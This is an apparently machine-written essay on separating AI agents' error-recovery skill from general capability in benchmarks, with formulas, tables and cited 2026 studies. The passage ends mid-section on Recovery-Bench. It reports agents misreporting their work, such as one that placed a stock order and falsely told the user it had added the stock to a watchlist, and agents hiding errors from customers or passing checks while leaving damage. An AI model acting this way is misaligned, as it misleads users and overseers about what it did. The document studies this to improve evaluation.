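# Separating error-recovery skill from general capability in agent evaluations

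## Why a raw recovery rate mostly measures general skill

Error recovery is an AI agent's ability to get a task back on course after something goes wrong, whether the agent made a mistake or a tool failed. It matters because agents now work through tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps, often unsupervised, and few attempts of that length go perfectly. Recovery is usually measured as the percentage of attempts that still succeeded after something went wrong. This rate is hard to interpret because an agent that is good at some kind of work also tends to notice its mistakes there and to do the rest of the task properly after fixing them. A high recovery rate may therefore reflect either unusual skill at recovering from errors or just general skill at the work.

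### Agents, faults and errors

An agent here is a language model that works on a task by taking actions and reading their results, together with the software around it, called the harness. The harness passes information between the model and the environment, and it may retry or repair some things on its own. For example, if the harness quietly repeats every timed-out request, almost any model will seem to recover well from timeouts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent evaluation measures the harness and model working together, so a recovery score also reflects both.

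An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations in one attempt. Evaluators judge success by the state of the environment when the attempt ends, not by the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the attempt succeeds only if the database contains a reservation.

Trouble can enter a trajectory in two ways. One is an injected fault, a failure that the evaluator inserts on purpose. For example, the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) made a tool call time out, removed a tool from the registry, or corrupted a returned value while keeping its type. Each fault occurred once and later calls behaved normally, so recovery was always possible. Some faults don't allow recovery. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a fault partly by whether a retry can succeed, and a retry can't succeed if a rate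 limit ends in a suspended account.

A natural error is a mistake the agent made itself during an ordinary attempt. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that meant to fill in the departure field on an airline's website but clicked the browser's address bar and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the site and resumed the query.

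A clean run is an attempt at the same task from the start, with no fault or error inserted. The share of clean runs in which the agent completes the task is its clean success rate, the simplest measure of general skill on those tasks. The raw recovery rate is the share of runs containing a fault or error that still end in success, with no adjustment for that skill. Some researchers, including Duan and colleagues, instead count a recovery as soon as the agent resolves the local problem, whether or not it goes on to complete the task.

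### What task success consists of

Long tasks make errors normal. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from a familiar baseline: if a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability p^N. At p = 0.99 that falls below one half at 69 steps. An agent that succeeded only when it was flawless would fail most long tasks, however careful it was at each step. So there are two routes to success:

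P(success) = P(no error) + P(error) × P(success given error)

The last factor is the raw recovery rate. An agent that errs in 40% of its runs and rescues half of them succeeds 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. So does an agent that errs in 20% of its runs and rescues none. Their overall success rates are the same even though only the first agent recovers from errors, which is a good reason to measure recovery separately.

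The equation holds only if a run without errors always succeeds, which depends on what the evaluator counts as an error. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra control robots on 12 manipulation benchmarks and state an intent with every action, and an automated critic judged whether each action achieved its intent. Episodes with no failed actions succeeded only 75.1% of the time. If a failed action counts as an error, the first term therefore becomes P(no error) × P(success given no error). The second route, success after an error, accounted for 49.8% of the successful episodes, and episodes with one or two failed actions still succeeded 40.3% of the time.

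The raw recovery rate is itself a product. To succeed after an error, an agent normally has to repair the damage and then finish what remains:

P(success given error) = P(repair given error) × P(finish given repair)

This product leaves out runs that succeed with the error uncorrected because the error was harmless. Such runs occur in the data from Duan and colleagues, discussed later, but the product is still accurate enough to reveal the problem. Its second factor is mostly ordinary skill at the task and has little to do with recovery.

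### Finishing skill inside the recovery rate

Suppose two agents each repair 70% of the faults they meet, but after a repair, one finishes the remaining work with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. Their raw recovery rates are 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% and 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. The 28-point gap comes entirely from the work after the repair. Equal rates can be just as misleading, since an agent that repairs 90% of faults and finishes the task after 50% of those repairs has a raw recovery rate of 45%, the same as an agent with those two percentages swapped.

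Whether an agent finishes a run after an error depends partly on how often it makes new ones. Wang and colleagues sketch a simple model in which a run is, at each step, clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. A clean run picks up an error with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r and fails for good with probability b. With the illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 lifts the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6, so repair can matter a great deal. But survival after an error also depends on q. With r still at 0.25 and b at 0.05, a run that has just gone wrong with 50 steps to go survives those steps 68% of the time if q is 0.03, but 47% of the time if q is 0.10. The second figure is lower because the agent makes new errors more often, and some of them end the run.

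*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark, scores the two factors separately. Each model continues from simulated scenes saved just after something has gone wrong, such as an object in the wrong place or a robot arm blocking the camera's view. Qwen3.8-Max corrected the error in 57.69% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 49.10%. Qwen3.8-Max both corrected the error and completed the rest of the task without further mistakes in 26.55% of cases, compared with 11.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-Max therefore completed 46% of its corrected runs without further mistakes and GPT-5.6 Sol 24%, so most of the difference in the end result arose after the correction.

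A small model in the same benchmark makes the point more starkly. When the trouble was a missing object or container, the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-2B corrected the error in 64.67% of cases, more often than either large model, and completed the task strictly in none. An evaluator with only the end-to-end figure would conclude that it cannot recover from such errors. (The strict criterion also fails a run for one irrelevant grasp or misplaced object, so ordinary completion rates would be somewhat kinder to all the models.)

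Published recovery rates should therefore follow overall success, and broadly they do. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that one web agent returned from 36% of its deviations from a human reference path and completed 38.41% of its tasks, while the other returned from 31% and completed 36.29%. The paper notes how closely the numbers align, but two agents are too few to establish a pattern.

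*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) tests six models on 150 tasks derived from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Annotators found a classifiable first error in 565 of 900 trajectories. They counted the agent as having recovered if, within ten decisions, it either completed the task or resumed making progress for two consecutive moves. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 65.7% of its first errors and GPT-6.1 Sol from 49.3%, while the other four models recovered from between 21.6% and 25.6%. Overall accuracy splits the models into the same two groups, with the GPT models at 66.4% and 66.0% and the rest between 24.2% and 38.9%.

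Accuracy does not fully predict recovery. Astra and Sol are level on accuracy but 16 points apart on recovery, and Qwen3.8-27B, the least accurate of the six, recovers slightly more often than the three models just above it. A recovery evaluation should measure these differences that accuracy doesn't explain, but they can't be interpreted from the raw rate because each model was recovering from its own errors.

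### The errors an agent makes are not a fair sample

That last circumstance causes a separate distortion, which can run in the opposite direction. Suppose finishing skill plays no part, so an agent succeeds whenever it makes no errors or repairs the error it makes. There are 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Two agents have identical repair skill, each recovering from 80% of its errors on easy tasks and 30% of its errors on hard tasks. They differ only in how often they make errors.

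| | Errors on easy tasks | Recovered | Errors on hard tasks | Recovered | Raw recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 40 | 32 | 50 | 15 | 47 of 90 (52%) |
| Strong agent | 5 | 4 | 40 | 12 | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The strong agent completes 71 of the 100 tasks, 55 without an error and 16 by recovering. The weak agent completes only 57 but has a much higher recovery rate, because most of the strong agent's errors occur on the hard tasks, where recovery is difficult for any agent. If each agent faced equal numbers of errors on easy and hard tasks, both would recover from 55% of them.

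Something similar may explain a result in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026). Li gave three older models 500 multi-step school mathematics problems and asked each to check and correct its own wrong solutions. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate, at 94.0%, but corrected only 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5-Turbo was 66.4% accurate and corrected 26.8% of its 168 errors, while Claude 3 Haiku was 70.4% accurate and corrected 29.1% of its 148. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors were calculation errors, while about three quarters of DeepSeek-Chat's were in the set-up or logic of the solution.

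The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 30 errors, the 95% interval for DeepSeek-Chat runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps both of the others, and nobody checked by hand how the models' errors were classified. The problems were also single questions, not tasks that an agent works through in an environment. Still, the case shows that a more capable model can have a lower raw recovery rate, and that readers can't tell from the rate alone whether the model is worse at repairing errors or has harder errors to repair.

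Comparing agents on the same tasks helps only partly. In Duan and colleagues' data, computer-use agents built on three models resolved 45.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 65.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 60.9% (Kimi K2.5) of their errors. On the tasks where all three had made errors, the figures were 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%. The rates for the two Claude models barely changed, but Kimi K2.5's fell by eight points, and the gap between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew from 5 points to nearly 12. Even on these shared tasks, the agents were dealing with different errors. One may have clicked the wrong menu where another had overwritten a file.

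Injecting faults means the agent no longer chooses its errors, but selection can still occur if some agents never encounter the fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two kinds of fault affected a particular tool that the task's reference solution calls. Some agents never called that tool, so these faults fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials. The paper excluded every trial in which the fault had not fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. That rule is reasonable, but it means that for those two faults, the agents' own routes helped determine which trials counted.

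Strong agents are better at finishing tasks, which raises their raw recovery rates, but the mix of errors they make tends to lower those rates. The rate alone doesn't show which effect is larger in a given benchmark.

### A 39-point gap in task completion

Duan and colleagues compared task completion with and without error recovery in ReInBench, their collection of agent trajectories from desktop and web tasks. Among 727 trajectories that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error and in 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. This 39.4-point difference may not all be due to recovery.

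The gap in completion rates doesn't show how much recovery helps, because recovery wasn't assigned at random. On an easy task, both fixing an error and finishing the rest of the work are easier. In an extreme case, recovery could have no effect, with agents completing 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones whether or not they recovered from their errors. If 83% of the fully recovered trajectories and 18% of the unrecovered ones came from easy tasks, the completion rates would be 60% and 21%, almost exactly what Duan and colleagues observed. Recovery does have some effect, since an unresolved error often blocks the task outright, but the same two percentages are consistent with a large effect, a small one or none.

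Differences in general skill, like differences in task difficulty, can produce a correlation between recovery and task success. ReInBench pools trajectories from four models, and a model that resolves more of its errors may complete more of its tasks for unrelated reasons. The errors also differ in severity. A fifth of the trajectories with no recovery still ended in success, so some of those errors cannot have mattered much. The number of errors also matters, because a trajectory with one error needs only one repair to count as fully recovered, while one with five errors needs five. Agents completed 18.0% of tasks when they had recovered from some but not all errors, slightly fewer than when they had recovered from none. If each repair simply added to the chance of success, the rate for partial recovery should fall between the rates for no recovery and full recovery. It probably doesn't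 because only trajectories with at least two errors can count as partially recovered.

Wang and colleagues give the same warning about observational studies of agent errors, noting that errors do not occur at random and that task difficulty may explain part of what follows them. The warning also applies to Du and colleagues' finding that, across their benchmarks, the recovery rate correlates at 0.81 with the success rate of episodes that include a failed action. GPT-6 Astra was the agent throughout, so the correlation cannot come from differences between agents. It could come from differences between benchmarks, since a setting in which a dropped object is easy to pick up again is probably easier overall.

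A sharper comparison holds both the model and the task fixed. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 pairs of model and task with three runs, 65.0% failed every time and 12.5% succeeded every time. A pooled comparison of successes with failures therefore largely compares able models on easy tasks with weaker models on hard ones. The paper instead takes the 515 pairs with mixed results and compares a model's successful runs with its own failed runs on the same task, so that capability and difficulty cancel out. The study measures how far runs stray from the usual set of tools rather than recovery, but a pooled figure like the 39-point gap lacks this control. A study of recovery that used this design would still have one problem, because a model may make a trivial error in one run of a task and a ruinous one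 in another.

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a set of tasks in clean runs. When an evaluator puts both into the same faulty situation, one completes 60% of the tasks and the other 40%. This difference is evidence of recovery skill, because neither general skill, as measured by the clean runs, nor the choice of errors explains it. Real agents are rarely so evenly matched, so evaluators have to create a fair comparison. They can have agents resume from shared checkpoints, for instance, or count only the tasks that an agent completed without the fault, as *UndoBench* (2026) does. Evaluators use such methods to estimate how well an agent would do after an error compared with an equally skilled agent, which the raw recovery rate does not show.

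## Deciding what counts as recovery

To compare how agents deal with the same error, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as a good outcome. If it is finishing the task, general skill affects the score again. Checking only whether the agent undid that particular error removes much of this influence, although an agent can repair an error and still fail the task. The evaluator also has to make two decisions that matter almost as much: how to count errors that have no fix, and whether to warn the agent about the error or leave the agent to discover it.

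### Repair and completion

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) scored repair and completion separately. They first collected natural errors by having ten open-weight models attempt tasks in three existing test environments. In τ²-bench, the agent is a telecom or banking representative who serves a simulated customer under company policy. In the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the agent receives scripted series of requests that change stored data, such as stock orders. In AppWorld, the agent operates personal apps through their programming interfaces.

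A program compared 4,568 attempts with reference solutions and flagged 1,886 suspicious changes, such as a wrong value or an unwanted record. Dokme and colleagues selected 129 errors from the flagged changes and saved the environment and the agent's history immediately after each one. Other agents can resume from these saved states, called checkpoints. Based on the screening, each checkpoint appears to contain exactly one unrepaired error.

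Twelve models resumed from the checkpoints with four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.4-mini, were not tested on AppWorld. At the first level, the agent got no help. At the second, it got one sentence saying that an earlier action was a mistake, and at the third, the sentence also identified the action. At the fourth, it got a description of the error and a plan for repairing it.

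A run counts as a correction if the effect of the error is gone when the run ends. It counts as a complete recovery if it also passes the task's original automatic check and leaves protected data intact. If the task involves a customer, the agent must also achieve the customer's goal, follow policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error.

Complete recovery was rare. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs unaided and 27% with a repair plan. It corrected the error more often, in 21% of runs unaided and 43% with a plan. Across all twelve models, a plan raised the correction rate from 2% to 11% but the complete recovery rate only from 2% to 5%.

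Many agents corrected the error and then failed the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors (26%) but completed no recoveries, because it didn't meet the customer's goal in any of those 10 cases. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 16 errors and completed 13 recoveries.

Some runs also passed the task check without correcting the error. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 17 of 38 τ²-bench tasks unaided without correcting any errors. This never happened in BFCL, presumably because its check compares the environment's state with the reference after every turn, so a leftover error makes the run fail. Evaluators who want to score completion should therefore confirm that the task check would catch the error if it remained.

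Even a thorough check of the environment can miss harm. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tools sometimes returned plausible but wrong values. Agents often didn't notice, yet the environment usually ended up much as it would have without the fault. The paper points out that a wrong value the agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing the environment.

The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a known fix. The model ran three times from each checkpoint, so every figure is out of 54. The last column uses a stricter rule that requires the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before correcting it.

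| Help given | Passed task check | Corrected error | Complete recovery | Complete recovery, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 27 | 20 | 9 |
| Notice | 51 | 33 | 27 | 7 |
| Location | 48 | 38 | 32 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 49 | 49 | 44 | 43 |

Help made no difference when recovery was measured by task completion, but it nearly doubled the score when recovery was measured by correction. Under the stricter rule, pointing out the faulty action lowered the agent's score, because the agent then tended to fix the error before telling the customer. The repair plans include a reminder to ask. All of these figures describe the same runs, so an evaluator should choose the definition of recovery before seeing any results.

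It also matters when the evaluator checks for a repair. Of the 84 BFCL runs that corrected the error at some point with a plan, 13 later undid the correction. Duan and colleagues check before the run ends and treat a recurrence as a new error, so they would count one recovery and possibly one failure in such a run. Dokme and colleagues count the run as uncorrected unless the agent fixes the error again. Scoring at the end is usually better for finding out what state the agent leaves behind.

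### Separating the repair from the remaining work

Correction and completion rates aren't enough to determine why an agent failed. It may not have known how to repair the error, it may have known but not done it, or it may have been unable to do the task even without the error. To separate these possibilities, Dokme and colleagues ran two extra conditions on 18 BFCL checkpoints with the ten open-weight models. In one, the repair plan listed the exact tool calls that would undo the error, but the agent still had to make them. In the other, the harness made those calls and added them to the history, and the agent continued from there. The table compares results from these conditions, each out of 180, with those from the ordinary runs and from clean runs of the same tasks by the same models, also out of 180.

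| Condition | Error corrected at end | Task completed | Completed, as a share of corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 | 3 | – |
| Repair plan | 48 | 27 | 56% |
| Exact corrective calls | 74 | 33 | 45% |
| Harness corrects the error | 163 | 83 | 51% |
| Clean run | – | 64 | – |

Corrections rose from 48 to 74 when the agent was given the exact calls for the repair, so working out those calls was part of the difficulty. But 106 runs still ended with the error in place. In those runs, the agent either failed to carry out the instructions or failed to keep the repair it had made.

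When the harness corrects the error, the result depends only on the agent's ability to do the remaining work. The agent completed the task in 83 of 180 such runs, or 46%. That is roughly the most one could expect from these models if they repaired every error, so the 3 completions without help are a less poor result when compared with 83 than with 180. In 17 of the 180 runs, the agent undid the harness's correction, and the error was still present at the end.

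The clean runs, which measure general skill on the whole task, succeeded 36% of the time, 10.6 percentage points less than the runs that the harness had corrected. The 95% interval for this difference is −2.0 to 25.3 points, so it may be due to chance. It may also be real, since an agent that resumes partway through has less left to get wrong. The clean runs also come from the same collection of attempts that supplied the errors, which probably lowers their success rate a little.

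The last column of the table shows the chance of finishing the task given a repair, which is the part of a raw recovery rate that reflects general skill. It stays near one half in all three assisted conditions, while the share of runs with a corrected error rises from 27% to 41% to 91%. Help therefore made repairs more common but had little visible effect on the work after them. The comparison is rough because different models and checkpoints contribute to each row, but it supports scoring the repair separately.

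### Errors that have no fix

Before evaluating any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They labelled a fix demonstrated if they could resume from the checkpoint and undo the error with permitted actions, and impossible if the environment's code showed that no available operation could undo it. A fix was demonstrated for 57 errors and impossible for 15, and the other 57 remained unknown.

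One of the impossible cases began when a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. No watchlist function was available, so the agent placed an order to buy a share and told the user that it had added the stock to the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it from the records, so no agent can restore the original state, however skilled it is. Failing to do so is no evidence of missing skill. (Cancelling the order and telling the user would still be much better than doing nothing, but a score based only on restoring the original state treats both as failures.)

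Including unfixable errors in the correction rate distorts comparisons most when each agent faces its own mistakes. Suppose two agents both correct 60% of their fixable errors. If 90% of one agent's errors are fixable and 50% of the other's are, their overall correction rates are 54% and 30%, although they are equally good at repair.

When every agent resumes from the same checkpoints, unfixable errors lower all the scores in the same proportion, so they can't change the ranking but do shrink the differences between agents. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 20 recoveries on the 75 checkpoints it attempted (27%) and GPT-5.4-mini completed 4 (5%), a gap of 22 points. If only the 37 checkpoints with a demonstrated fix are counted, the same recoveries give rates of 54% and 11%, a gap of 43 points.

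Agents corrected 4 of the 57 errors labeled unknown, so that label doesn't mean an error is unfixable. No run corrected an error labeled impossible. The most sensible main score therefore uses only errors with a demonstrated fix, with the figure for all errors beside it. This restriction tends to over-represent simple errors that affect a single field, because researchers can more often demonstrate a fix for those.

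An agent may also lack the information it needs to find a demonstrated fix. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, 12 went uncorrected by every model in every run. Nine of the 12 were in AppWorld, where agents with a plan restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60 runs. Some of these errors may be too hard for current agents, and others may require information that the agent no longer has.

Some errors can only be prevented, because the action that causes them also makes them impossible to fix. Dokme and colleagues checked 30 of the original BFCL attempts step by step and found this in nine. In 14 others, the agent could still have fixed the error at the end of the attempt, and the remaining seven were unclear.

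### Retrying, switching or stopping

An evaluator who injects faults can decide whether each one has a fix instead of having to find out. But if the evaluator makes tools fail at random, chance determines whether a fix exists. An agent that blindly repeats a call then looks robust if the failure clears, while one that retries sensibly gets no credit if the next call also fails.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting the correct response for each episode in advance. In some episodes the original tool remains usable, so retrying can work. In others one route is blocked throughout, and the agent must switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the problem on. Tools that aren't blocked still fail at random, but at most twice in a row, so chance failures can't make a "retry" episode unsolvable.

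*Bench2Robust* tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, with and without failures. The failures lowered completion rates in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. A model's completion rate without failures did not fully predict the size of its drop. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 64.9% to 56.1%, while GLM-4.7 fell from 60.5% to 29.8%. These figures include no credit for stopping, because the underlying benchmarks' automatic checks count only completed tasks. *Bench2Robust* therefore uses the hopeless episodes for training but not for evaluation.

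Other benchmarks do score stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts obstacles into software repair tasks and specifies the right response to each. For example, an agent should seek outside help if the source folder is read-only, but retry if the sandbox fails twice and then works. The paper also marks the step at which an agent's tool results show that it needs outside help. In runs with an obstacle that called for outside help, agents nearly always reached that step, after 7.5 steps on average. Without a dedicated tool for asking a human, they then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

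Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human cut that share to 6.7%, but it also led agents to give up in ten runs where the sandbox would have recovered. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A fair test of this decision needs both hopeless and recoverable faults, because with only one kind an agent could do well by always quitting or never quitting. The agent also shouldn't be able to tell which kind it faces before investigating.

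Credit for stopping also needs an exact rule. When a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the agent credit for reporting the failure and saying that it can't finish, but not for inventing the missing information or presenting a workaround as a complete result.

A task labeled "hopeless" can turn out to be solvable. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates impossible tasks by removing critical tools from solvable ones. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed just over 94% as impossible. On the rest, an agent that found a way to succeed would have lost credit for not stopping.

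### Noticing an error and repairing it when told

An agent has to notice an error before it can deliberately repair it. A warning removes that step, so trials with and without one measure different skills. If an injected fault produces an error message, that message is already a warning of sorts. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, compared with 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. An evaluator who measures noticing needs this false-alarm rate, because otherwise an agent that reported a problem every time would get a perfect score.

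In that study, agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). This comparison mixes different types of fault. Among faults of the same type, agents recovered more often when they noticed the fault, but this link became weaker and statistically uncertain once the analysis also allowed for differences between models.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, found a similarly small difference on long desktop tasks. Six agents resumed their own failed attempts without a warning, up to 25 steps after the decisive error. Averaged across the agents, the success rate was 15.6% when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified the problem but repaired only part of the damage or none of it.

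Noticing errors doesn't closely follow general skill either. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but recognised at most 18.5% of its own errors at any of the six resumption points. OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% of those tasks and recognised between 14.1% and 26.1% of its errors. But each agent was tested on its own mistakes, and a weak agent's may be easier to spot.

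The levels of help in SecondChance allow a more direct test, because the errors stay the same and only the information changes. Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, had almost no effect. Of 455 τ²-bench runs at each level, the models corrected the error in 9 without help, 11 with a notice and 14 with the location, and all of these corrections came from GPT-6.1 Sol. With a repair plan, the total rose to 54. BFCL had 11 corrections at each of the first three levels and 72 with a plan.

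This could mean that the models knew about the error but couldn't work out a repair, or that they ignored the warning. Without a plan, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the error to the customer in at most 6% of its τ²-bench runs on errors with a known fix, even when the notice had just pointed it out. Acknowledging an error also doesn't show that a model can fix it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of these runs but didn't correct the error in any of them.

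In the repeated runs, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 27 of 54 errors without help and 33 with a notice. If the notice only makes the agent aware of the error, the agent was already noticing roughly 82% (27 of 33) of the errors it could repair once warned. Giving it the error's location led to five more corrections, and giving it a repair plan led to another eleven, so diagnosing errors and planning repairs together limited this model more than noticing errors did. The runs cover only 14 telecom tasks, so the exact proportions could easily change.

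*Bench2Robust* also tested advice, in the form of a prompt listing alternative tools, rules for retrying and past recovery rates. It raised Qwen3-4B's completion rate under failures from 20.1% to 36.9%, while completion without failures hardly changed (64.3% to 65.3%). The benefit was largest for faults that produced an error message. With server errors, for example, completion rose from 6.2% to 31.2%, but with plausible false values it fell from 33.8% to 29.2%. Advice about what to do after a failure is of little use to an agent that hasn't noticed one. (The prompt also incorporated the outcomes of earlier test episodes, an advantage that the unaided model didn't have.)

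Whichever condition the evaluator chooses, a recovery score shouldn't require the agent to state that it noticed the error. Duan and colleagues recorded 725 recoveries, and 172 of them had no visible moment of recognition, so requiring an acknowledgement would discard nearly a quarter of the total. In a typical case, an agent might switch between two product pages for a while and then choose the right product. Telling the user about a harmful error is important, but it is a separate outcome.

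### Agents that fix the error and leave the user stranded

Scoring repair alone rewards an agent for correcting its mistake even if it then abandons the user's task. In SecondChance's repeated τ²-bench runs with a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 34 of 54 errors but completed no recoveries, while GPT-5.5 corrected 29 and completed 21. A score based on repair alone ranks Llama-3.3-70B first, at 63% to 54%, although few users would prefer that model.

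Scoring completion alone creates the reverse problem. Without help, GPT-5.5 passed the task check in 36 of the same 54 cases but corrected no errors. Judged by its 67% completion score, it would seem to recover well, but it had finished the requested work without repairing the damage.

Llama-3.3-70B's failure to finish is also weak evidence of how well it recovers from errors. It passed none of the 38 τ²-bench tasks when it resumed without help, but the ten open-weight models together had succeeded in only 28 of their 298 original attempts in that environment. These tasks are hard for such models even when there is no error to repair. Penalising Llama-3.3-70B for not finishing would bring general capability back into the recovery score.

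An agent can leave a task unfinished without abandoning the user. Across all twelve models in the main study, 54 τ²-bench runs with a plan ended with the error corrected. Seventeen were complete recoveries. In another 30, the agent made an acceptable correction and either acknowledged the unfinished work or passed the customer to a human. Dokme and colleagues rejected three of the remaining runs and could not reach a decision on the other four.

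Passing the customer on is an easy standard to meet, however, and most agents that did so never explained what remained to be done. Some handover reports in *Knowing When to Stop* also left out information. An AI judge found that almost all of them identified the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done and tested. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82.0% of the runs that required it, yet only 52.7% of its reports contained enough information for someone to take over.

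The objection therefore holds for choosing an agent to deploy, but it doesn't justify combining repair and completion into one number. The better primary measure of recovery is the share of fixable errors the agent has corrected by the end of the run, reported with the level of help it received. The evaluator should also report how often the agent damaged other data, concealed the error from the user, finished the task, or handed it over in a usable state. By these measures, Llama-3.3-70B is slightly better than GPT-5.5 at carrying out a repair plan but far worse at serving the customer afterwards.

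## Putting every agent in the same faulty state

Correction rates are comparable only if the agents faced the same errors. In a matched-state comparison, every agent resumes from the same checkpoint. The evaluator collects trajectories that contain errors, locates the error in each, restores the environment to a point after it, and checks the restoration. The evaluator then rewrites the history in each agent's format, lets each agent continue, and scores the outcome. Mistakes or arbitrary choices at any stage can change the scores.

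### Building a checkpoint

The errors usually come from ordinary attempts by one or more source models. Many evaluators keep only failed attempts. This excludes every error the source model repaired, so the collection leans towards errors that are hard to repair. Dokme and colleagues also searched successful attempts for errors.

The error often occurs long before a run visibly breaks down. Hu and colleagues analysed 619 failures by six agents on long desktop workflows and found a median of 17 steps between the decisive error and the first clear sign of it. They define the decisive error as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open a restaurant order history at step 3, but the mistake became apparent only at step 43. To find the decisive errors, they built workflows in which they knew the correct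 value at every step, compared each failed run with those values, and had people check the result.

Automatic labelling is cheaper but less reliable. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang et al., 2026), a benchmark of smartphone tasks, used a language model to locate the first error in its larger set of cases. In a test of this method, 90.8% of the steps the model flagged matched the human labels. At that rate, roughly one checkpoint in eleven is in the wrong place, and some of those may contain no error.

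A history can also contain several errors. Hu and colleagues had experts repair any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each agent inherits exactly one error. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the edited history is no longer quite what any agent produced.

To restore the environment, the evaluator can restart the task and replay the recorded actions, or load a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the whole machine. Replay needs no model calls, so it costs little. With either method, the files, running programs and model's history must all come from the same point in the trajectory. Otherwise the history would include actions whose effects are missing. *Belayer* (2026), a system for restarting interrupted training runs, treats this requirement as a basic principle.

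Replay doesn't always reach the same state. Lim and colleagues could restore 65 of their 80 human-checked cases this way. In the other 15, the recorded actions led to a different state, often because the phone orders its menus by recent use and earlier tasks had changed that order. The researchers rebuilt the intended states by hand and saved snapshots. Discarding these cases would have made the test harder, because all 16 agents in the main comparison had higher success rates on the snapshot cases than on the replayed ones (60.0% versus 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example).

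A matching screenshot is not enough to confirm that a restoration worked. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that a hidden configuration file can change while the screen looks identical. They replay each successful trajectory several times and keep it only if it succeeds every time. To test whether a state is equivalent to an earlier one, they run the remaining recorded actions from it and check that the task still succeeds. An evaluator could adapt this to failed trajectories by checking that the remaining actions reproduce the same final state, including files and databases.

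The agents then need a history they can read. Hu and colleagues store every action in a shared format and convert it to the format of whichever agent takes over. Lim and colleagues do the same, and they don't mark the history as another model's work, so the earlier steps look like the agent's own. The evaluator should start each run from a fresh copy of the checkpoint, and either give every agent the same warning or give none of them one. The evaluator then scores the runs using the definition of recovery they have already chosen.

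### What matching removes and what it leaves

Starting every agent from the same faulty state removes the differences that arise when agents make different errors at different times. Recovery rates still depend on skill at the remaining task, and more so the earlier the checkpoint falls. Suppose two agents each repair 70% of the errors in a shared set. After a repair, one gets each remaining step right with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.97, and a single new mistake ruins the task. With 10 steps left, their recovery rates are 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰ = 63% and 0.7 × 0.97¹⁰ = 52%. With 50 steps left, they are 42% and 15%. The gap more than doubles with the earlier checkpoint, even though both agents are equally good at repair.

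### Recovery-Bench

Based on a matched-state comparison, Letta, a company that develops agents, claimed in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (August 2025) that recovery is a capability in its own right. The test uses tasks from Terminal-Bench, which agents work on by typing commands into a terminal. Letta had gpt-4o-mini attempt the tasks and kept the failed attempts. Five stronger models then took over the environments and action histories that gpt-4o-mini had left behind.

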